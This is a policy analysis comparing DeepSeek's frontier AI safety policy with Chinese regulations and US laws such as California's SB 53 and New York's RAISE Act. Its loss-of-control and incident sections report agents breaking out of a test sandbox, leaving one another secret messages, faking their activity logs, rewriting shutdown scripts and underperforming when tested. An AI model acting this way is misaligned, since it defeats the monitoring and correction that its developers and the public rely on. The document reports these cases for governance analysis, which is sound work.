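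The level DeepSeek assigns its models also depends on which reference models it chooses. Concordia AI used GPT-5.6 Sol as its American comparison in November, although OpenAI had released the more capable Astra in September. DeepSeek's models would reach L3 sooner if it compared them with Sol than with Astra. Astra is also hard for outsiders to measure, because OpenAI restricts its most advanced cyber functions to approved users. If DeepSeek tested only the public version, it would underestimate the frontier and place its own models at too high a level, though this would be an error on the side of caution.

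The red-line analysis limits the problem at L2 and L3. A red line can stay where it is when competitors improve, so a model that falls from L3 to L2 still needs the same analysis. DeepSeek does not require the analysis at L1. If another company published a model well beyond DeepSeek's red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that was also beyond the line could be L1. Only the general rule about unacceptable risk could then prevent its publication, and DeepSeek could argue that the added risk was small. The policy therefore constrains DeepSeek much less when another company has already published a model with the same dangerous ability than when DeepSeek would be the first. DeepSeek could fix much of this by requiring a red-line analysis at every level once the strongest open-weight model comes close to a red line.

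### Chinese and European parallels

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the second version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Concordia AI helped write the framework, which it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory first published in July 2025. DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory showed how the first version works in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It assessed models in seven areas, which fit easily into DeepSeek's four:

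- Cyber offence corresponds to cyberattacks.
- Biological and chemical risks are the same in both.
- Persuasion and manipulation correspond to harmful manipulation.
- Uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between models would mostly come under loss of control.

The laboratory analysed each risk by where a model is deployed, where the threat comes from, and which of the model's abilities make the threat possible. Similarly, Liu reports that DeepSeek sees systemic risk as a product of a model's abilities, its tendencies, the resources it can use, and the setting it operates in.

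The thresholds are less alike. The laboratory's red lines, and the yellow lines it uses for early warning, are both meant to mark how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek also has a red line, but it uses comparisons with competitors to decide when to check it. Those comparisons replace the yellow line, and their results depend on the market as well as on the model.

The close match with the European Union's code of practice, by contrast, does not prove that DeepSeek borrowed from it. The Chinese framework and several American ones cover much the same ground, so DeepSeek could have arrived at its list without reading the code.

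If DeepSeek did have the code in mind, it followed the code's list of risks more closely than its rules on thresholds. Signatories promise "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, in a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes. L1, L2 and L3 are fairly measurable, but they rank a model against its rivals and don't set a limit on acceptable risk. DeepSeek's red lines are supposed to set that limit, but the company has not put numbers on them.

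### Whether openness itself brings security

DeepSeek balances the benefits of publishing a model's weights against the danger. It argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and make society less dependent on any single provider. They also let defenders adapt a model to their own systems and run it locally.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, went further in an internal memo of July 2026, arguing that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). On this view, a model that only a few companies control is itself a security problem, because few people can find its flaws and everyone else depends on those companies' judgement.

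This point has some merit, especially for flaws in the model itself. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine Astra's weights, whereas any university with enough computers can study DeepSeek's. But the argument that open software is safer depends partly on updates. When someone finds a flaw in an open program, its developers fix it and users install the new version. If someone finds that a published model is good at planning attacks, the developer can publish a safer one, but attackers can keep using the old one.

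Openness also helps defenders more against some risks than others. A security team can use an open model to find and fix a flaw in its software before an attacker finds it. There is no comparable fix for a population exposed to a new pathogen, and vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software patches. DeepSeek assesses each area separately, so it could give more credit for defensive uses in cybersecurity than in biology, but its three levels work the same way in all four areas.

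A month later, Zhipu's conduct was more cautious than the memo. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company, now called Z.ai, warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners evaluated the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks.

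Two weeks is enough time to catch obvious failures and warn some defenders, but many organisations take longer to install a security update. Tang could reply that the partners' tests were a form of participation and oversight. They were also a temporary barrier, which Z.ai evidently thought was worth having.

The Chinese government has tolerated this approach so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. It adds that China benefits because open models put its technology into workflows around the world and may earn goodwill. But Popa cites a report that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best open models. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as the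 cyber and biological risks of open models approach those of the leading American models, China may find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

DeepSeek's policy lets it act before the government does. The company can withhold one model's weights while continuing to publish others, and it can tell officials that it has a procedure for deciding what to release. Both options are useful to DeepSeek even if the procedure never stops a release.

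### Other Chinese companies

DeepSeek has since published the kind of framework that METR and the Future of Life Institute found missing, but no other Chinese company appears to have done so by early December 2026.

Other developers have taken steps in the same direction. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter that October mention a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. These measures may reduce risk as much as a published policy would, or more. But ByteDance could reorganise its department, or Moonshot loosen its curbs, without anyone outside noticing, and the public can't learn from either measure at what point the company would refuse to release a model. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 doesn't reveal such a threshold either. The company held the model back because it judged that particular model to be risky, and it has published no rule that would require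 it to do the same with the next one.

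## What Chinese rules require and how they shape company promises

A Chinese company has legal duties before it opens a chatbot to the public, even if it has never published a safety policy. China has no single AI law that sets out these duties. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but Concordia AI noted that by late 2025 the legislature's plans had become vaguer and no longer treated the law as urgent. Ministries and regulators have instead issued binding rules on particular subjects, called "measures", and many standards and frameworks that are not binding in themselves.

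| Text | Legal weight | Whom it covers | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Keep illegal content out; for services that can sway public opinion, a security assessment and a filing | The Cyberspace Administration and other departments; warnings, orders to correct, suspension, and penalties under other laws |
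| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Universities, research institutes and companies | An ethics committee that reviews AI projects before they proceed | Ten institutions issued them; later standards will fill in much of the detail |
| Generative AI safety standard, in force since November 2025 | Recommended, but it supports the filing system | Service providers | Limits on illegal content in training data and output | No penalty of its own |
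| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Developers, providers and users | Safety measures that match the level of risk | None |

### Filing a chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration and six other departments issued the Interim Measures in July 2023. The rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a model that a company keeps in-house or offers only abroad.

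A provider that finds illegal content in its output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. A general chatbot open to everyone almost certainly qualifies as such a service.

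Regulators punish violations of the Measures under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information where those apply. Otherwise they can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Suspension is a heavier sanction than any in the industry's joint pledges. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepSeek's and Baidu's user policies followed the Measures closely, and the threat of suspension helps explain why.

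The Measures do not, however, set a level of dangerous ability at which a company must stop, and they may barely apply to publishing weights. TC260's later safety standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface. A Chinese firm that downloads weights and builds a public chatbot on them fits that definition, but a company that only uploads weights for others to run does not clearly fit it. DeepSeek's strictest promise is about releasing weights, which the main binding rule was not written to cover.

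### A recommended standard that matters in practice

The safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical targets for meeting the general duty to control content. The "T" in its code marks it as a recommended national standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by missing one of its targets. But its introduction says it supports "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation". A provider that ignored it would probably have trouble showing the regulator that its service was safe.

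Providers must sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of sampled output must be free of the 31 risks listed in the appendix, so a model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain one of those risks. The model must also refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all the others, so a provider can't raise the model's score by having it refuse everything.

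The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing. Chinese providers therefore had a reason to test models without filters even before DeepSeek promised to do so for published weights. But like xAI's pass mark, it counts answers and doesn't measure how much harm a single answer could do.

In introducing their translation, CSET's editors question how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and frequently update their models. A provider might meet the standard when it files and then release several new versions. The standard mentions repeat testing after an update, but only as an example of what a provider may do.

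### A committee before the project begins

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued ethics review measures for AI on 2 April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase.

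An institution can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, which a service centre can also do, as long as it didn't do the first. Because the committee reviews the project rather than a finished service, it could in principle question a dangerous experiment, or the release of a model's weights, that the Interim Measures would not cover.

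How much the rule constrains a company depends on details that were still missing in the spring. AI Safety in China describes no penalty for a company that skips a review or approves a reckless project. CAICT and another state institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, planned standards on how to assess ethical risk, run a committee and choose qualified reviewers. Until those standards exist, a company can probably satisfy much of the rule with a committee of its own staff that asks few hard questions.

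### Newer rules

The rules issued since then are narrower. A regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, bans virtual partners for minors and requires providers to act when a user is at risk of suicide, including by contacting a guardian or emergency contact. It specifies a harm and the required response more exactly than most voluntary promises do.

In May the Cyberspace Administration issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and say users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. That brings them closer to the concerns of the American frameworks, but a requirement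 to "improve" does not set a level that developers must reach.

AI Safety in China reported that legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The clause shows their attention to the subject more than it adds duties for developers. In October 2026, China introduced export controls on AI. Concordia AI described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight", so Chinese companies can apparently still publish at least some models.

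### Framework 3.0 and DeepSeek's policy

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, less than three months before DeepSeek published its policy. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

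The framework sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the model, algorithm, data or computing equipment. Application risks arise in use, for example when an agent has too many permissions or a robot misjudges its surroundings. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

| Risk | TC260's framework | DeepSeek's policy |
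|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Easier attacks for unskilled people, outdated defences, and agents that decide on an attack by themselves | One of its four areas |
| Loss of control | Models that refuse to shut down, deceive testers, hide abilities or take access without permission | One of its four areas |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Version 2.0 covered knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | One of its four areas, without nuclear weapons or missiles |
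| Manipulation | Includes emotional dependence on robots and manipulation by them | Large-scale changes to behaviour or beliefs |
| Illegal content, bias and misuse of personal data | Covered | Outside the four areas |
| Effects on society and work | Covered; version 2.0 described falling demand for traditional labour | Outside the four areas |
| Accidents with robots | Covered | Outside the four areas |
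| Foreign export controls that cut off chips and software | Covered | Outside the four areas |

The lower half of the table does not mean that DeepSeek ignores those risks. It has to control illegal content on its hosted service whatever its policy covers, and a company can't do much by itself about national demand for labour. The state text also has more purposes than a company policy does. For example, its complaint about foreign countries that block supplies is a point of trade policy, which no developer could turn into a test for a new model.

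The two texts are closest on loss of control. TC260 describes models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did badly when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. The last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make safety tests unreliable, which is also a problem for DeepSeek because its release decisions start from test results.

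TC260 and DeepSeek grade risk quite differently. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that TC260 introduced its grading principles in version 2.0 of the framework. In version 3.0, the grade depends on where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. DeepSeek compares a model's dangerous abilities with those of competing models.

A modest model that sorts emergency patients in a thousand hospitals would score high on two of TC260's three measures, because a mistake could kill and many hospitals use it. DeepSeek would probably place the same model at L1, its lowest level, in all four areas. DeepSeek can also grade a model that is excellent at cyberattacks before release, when it has no users. TC260's method requires a setting and a scale of use, which nobody knows in advance for weights that anyone can download.

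DeepSeek's policy is therefore more precise about release than TC260's framework. It specifies which checks each level requires and who must approve, while the framework's general principle is that measures should match the grade. TC260 warns that users can remove open models' safety mechanisms and that the developer can't repair every copy. It is just as critical of closed models, because outsiders can't easily inspect their rules. Its remedies have been weaker. The second version's technical answer to open-model risks was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from such models to others, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found "unsatisfying".

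### Companies as rule-takers and drafters

The rules have most clearly affected what companies promise about who decides. DeepSeek's ethics committee, which approves the release of weights at L2 and L3, is the kind of body that the April measures require. DeepSeek might have created one anyway, and other companies had ethics committees before 2026. But DeepSeek gave its committee power over releases, which the ministries do not appear to have asked for. Because the rules already required a committee to conduct reviews, DeepSeek may have found it easier to promise that the committee could also veto releases.

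Companies also influence the state. More than half of the 41 organisations listed as drafters of the generative AI standard are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. Tencent, ByteDance, Zhipu and Moonshot are not on the list. The other drafters include universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

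Companies that help write a test have an interest in being able to pass it. The list doesn't show who proposed the 90% figure or who argued for a higher one, so we can't tell from it how far that interest shaped the result. The final text is much more detailed than the 2024 draft, particularly on personal information and copyright, which suggests the companies didn't simply weaken it. The companies may also have contributed knowledge that officials lacked, such as how often a filter fails or what it costs to review a training set by hand.

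Industry practice can also become an official standard. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report on the new framework, Tang Ning of an alliance of Chinese cybersecurity companies said that industry bodies can bring users and security firms together to write group standards, which can become industry or national ones. Singer traced a similar path from the AIIA's early pledge to regulation. CAICT is involved at several stages. It drafts the AIIA's pledges, is writing standards for ethics committees and has signalled that it may set up a centre to carry out ethics reviews.

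Drafts can also become softer after consultation. The December 2025 draft of the AI companion rule required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user is suicidal. The final version requires "necessary intervention measures". AI Safety in China had expected officials to drop demands that companies would find hard to meet at scale. Companies benefited from the change, though that doesn't prove they lobbied for it. Officials tightened protections for children at the same time, so feasibility was clearly not their only concern.

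### Content compliance or fear of losing control

Observers disagree about what this activity means. Alvin Wang Graylin left the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with the impression that Chinese laboratories treat safety as an obligation to comply with rules, not as a research priority of their own (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. In Graylin's account, loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

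In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described people in Chinese industry as occupied mainly with existing problems such as chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright. The standard with the firmest numerical requirements is about content. CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models follow domestic laws, policies and values.

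State texts support a different reading. In 2024, the first version of TC260's framework said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". The third adds models improving themselves and lists behaviour testers have already seen. In between, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control". According to Graylin and colleagues, one AI safety researcher at the event joked that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me".

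Graylin's evidence comes from private conversations whose unnamed participants may not have been typical. But people often say in private what they would leave out of an official document, and a laboratory's daily priorities affect its models more than a speech does. The state texts are public and have changed in the same direction for three years. Their weakness is that a government can very easily add a paragraph to a voluntary framework.

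Both readings can be true, because the warnings about loss of control are mostly in speeches and guidance, while the rules with penalties still deal mainly with content, data, filing and particular groups of users. A laboratory that treats safety as a matter of compliance will therefore spend most of its safety effort on content, even if its leaders know the warnings in Framework 3.0.

CAICT's low ranking of loss of control in November 2025 may also be out of date. CAICT rated the severity very high but the likelihood and the maturity of the technology low. The incidents TC260 described ten months later bear directly on likelihood and maturity, so the same method might now give a higher rank.

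DeepSeek's policy is the best evidence that at least one laboratory has done more than the rules require, because no binding rule required the company to name loss of control as a risk or to consider withholding a model's weights. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Tang Jie of Z.ai had begun to speak publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. But DeepSeek may also have been anticipating government limits on open models.

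### What would make a promise enforceable

The main duties in the April ethics measures do not require DeepSeek's ethics committee to apply the company's red lines. Suppose DeepSeek published the weights of an L3 model without asking the committee. If the measures required a review of the project, the company might have broken the law. Now suppose the committee met, found that the model had crossed a red line, and approved the release anyway. DeepSeek would have broken its own policy much more seriously, but it would have held the review.

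The regulator could close this gap by requiring companies to include their release conditions in their filings and treating a breach as a false or outdated filing. To cover published weights, the rules would have to require a filing for publishing them, as they now do for opening a service to the public. The state could also write the conditions into a mandatory national standard, coded "GB" rather than "GB/T". Either approach would need a clearer threshold than DeepSeek's, because an inspector can't easily enforce an expert judgement that the margin was sufficient.

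Existing law gives companies a way to bind themselves. Under China's Standardization Law, companies publicly declare which standards they follow, including ones they have written themselves. Their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards, and a company whose product falls short can be liable in civil law. DeepSeek could declare its tests and red lines as such a standard, but it has described them as an internal framework that can evolve, which carries much less legal risk. Because the law covers technical requirements, a court would find "fewer than one success in 100 trials" far easier to apply than "acceptable risk".

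Courts could also use a promise as evidence. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company that skipped a test its own policy listed as necessary would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. This could discourage companies from promising much, unless courts also held companies that made no promises to the standard of the better ones.

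Any of these routes would require access to the evidence. DeepSeek records its safety margin internally, so an outsider might learn of a breach only after someone had been hurt. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV that Framework 3.0 combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, carried by CNR, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said routine professional testing was still lacking for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

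A penalty imposed after a release would do little about published weights, because nobody can recall them. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. The state could then stop a release whether or not the company had promised to hold it back. Creating this power would require a law that China has been considering since 2023. A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research on broader AI legislation was accelerating. But two articles in state media that April had argued against a comprehensive law, one of them on the ground that conditions were "not ripe".

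## When American law can hold a company to its word

Chinese providers must file a general chatbot with the regulator before opening it to the public, but American companies need no such clearance. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local noted. American officials have instead asked companies for promises, and California now requires the largest developers to keep the ones they publish. Older laws against misleading customers and investors can also apply to voluntary promises.

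### What Washington asked for

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models before release to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The other four were to mark AI-generated audio and images, report each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

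The commitments set no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. A company could find that its new model helps novices make a weapon, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise to test. The commitments were to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, so a company might now argue that state law has ended part of its pledge.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader and also voluntary. Under its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), an organisation assigns responsibility, works out where people will use a system and who could get hurt, measures the risks, and deals with the worst ones first. NIST advises organisations to stop developing a system that presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks. But each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, and therefore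 what counts as unacceptable.

Biden's 2023 executive order had more legal force. Developers whose training runs passed its computing thresholds had to report their training plans, their protections for the model weights, and their safety test results to the government. The order did not forbid them to release a model that tested badly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a further order in June 2026 provided for voluntary testing.

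Company frameworks are more specific than any of these texts. Officials asked for steps such as testing and reporting, while companies like OpenAI and Anthropic wrote down which AI abilities would require stronger safeguards. This division of labour was sensible in 2023 because the companies had most of the expertise and could revise a threshold faster than an agency could, but it also let a company raise its own threshold without outside approval.

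### California's duty to comply

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A year after the veto, he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. According to a press release on the bill, it "codifies these voluntary commitments", which companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

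The statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same as the main threshold in Biden's order. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The definitions do not depend on where a company is based, so Alibaba, whose revenue is far above $500 million, could in principle qualify if it trained a big enough model. California might struggle to enforce the law against it, however.

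A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of deaths.

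The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, protection of the model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or prescribe the tests. Its main innovation is the duty to comply, which lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own rules even if nobody was hurt.

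This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "outside biologists will test every model" can break the law by skipping one test, a risk it can greatly reduce by writing "we will seek outside tests where feasible" instead. California could limit the problem by requiring more specific frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, treats the required level of detail as one of the choices the state must make early.

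Several other duties make a breach easier to discover. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outsiders, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company that skipped a test must either omit it from the summary, which a careful reader might notice, or lie about it. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. It does not protect contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill late in the process, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

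The act separately bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. The late amendments cut this limit from $10 million. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and $1 million is less than a hundred-thousandth of that. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic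 risk would break the act but owe no civil penalty under it.

Whether a company has violated SB 53 can depend on how its framework is worded. In an early dispute, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that were not in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods. A court would have to choose between these readings, and if OpenAI's reading were wrong, its good faith would not settle the matter.

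### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, steals them or alters them, and this leads to death or injury.
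- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold". No one had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

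The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported on the incident. Mission Local says they found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much like the deception in the fourth category. The state could still reasonably conclude that the agents' behavior did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it answered before it had that evidence.

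Even a report to the state would not have informed the public directly, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law and the emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027. After the break-in, OpenAI's leaders said they wanted the law strengthened. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

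### New York's version and the federal threat

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law no longer contains that ban. It now closely tracks SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

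| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same revenue threshold |
| The framework | The developer must publish it and comply with it | The developer must publish it and adhere to it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
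| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules and enforce them |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, by one law firm's account |

The law firm is Morrison Foerster, writing in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In December 2025, Hochul's office had announced a higher limit of $3 million for repeat violations. The difference in who enforces the two laws may matter more than the penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad, so New York may be able to demand more detailed frameworks by regulation. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

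The federal government has tried several times to block state AI laws. In 2025, before California enacted SB 53, Congress failed to pass a moratorium on them (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt, through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

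An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The agencies would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or Congress would have to pass a new statute. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment report still treated SB 53 as a law that California was putting into practice.

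### When a safety promise misleads customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry. It has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it mattered to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

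The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made voluntary privacy promises enforceable in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, by treating broken promises as deception. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The settlement placed Facebook under an order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The order made the later penalty possible, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

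In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean the FTC has found a violation.

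The FTC would find a case harder to make over a safety framework than over a privacy setting, because Facebook's users chose their settings themselves, while few people read a framework before subscribing to a chatbot. It would have a stronger argument about business customers such as banks and hospitals, which often ask about a supplier's safety procedures. It would also need a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "We test every covered model before release", rather than one that is mostly a judgement, such as "we sufficiently minimize severe risks".

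The states have similar laws, and several have used them against OpenAI, mostly over what the company told ordinary users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the evidence includes LinkedIn advertisements promising parents "always-on teen safety protections". In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as still undecided. An advertisement aimed at parents is a good basis for a deception claim because there is little doubt about who read it or why it mattered to them.

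California's suit concerns statements closer to the promises in a safety framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

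The complaint's title page cites two laws, and neither is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state must show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular person relied on them. The other is the law on public nuisance, which doesn't require a broken promise. The state must show instead that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares.

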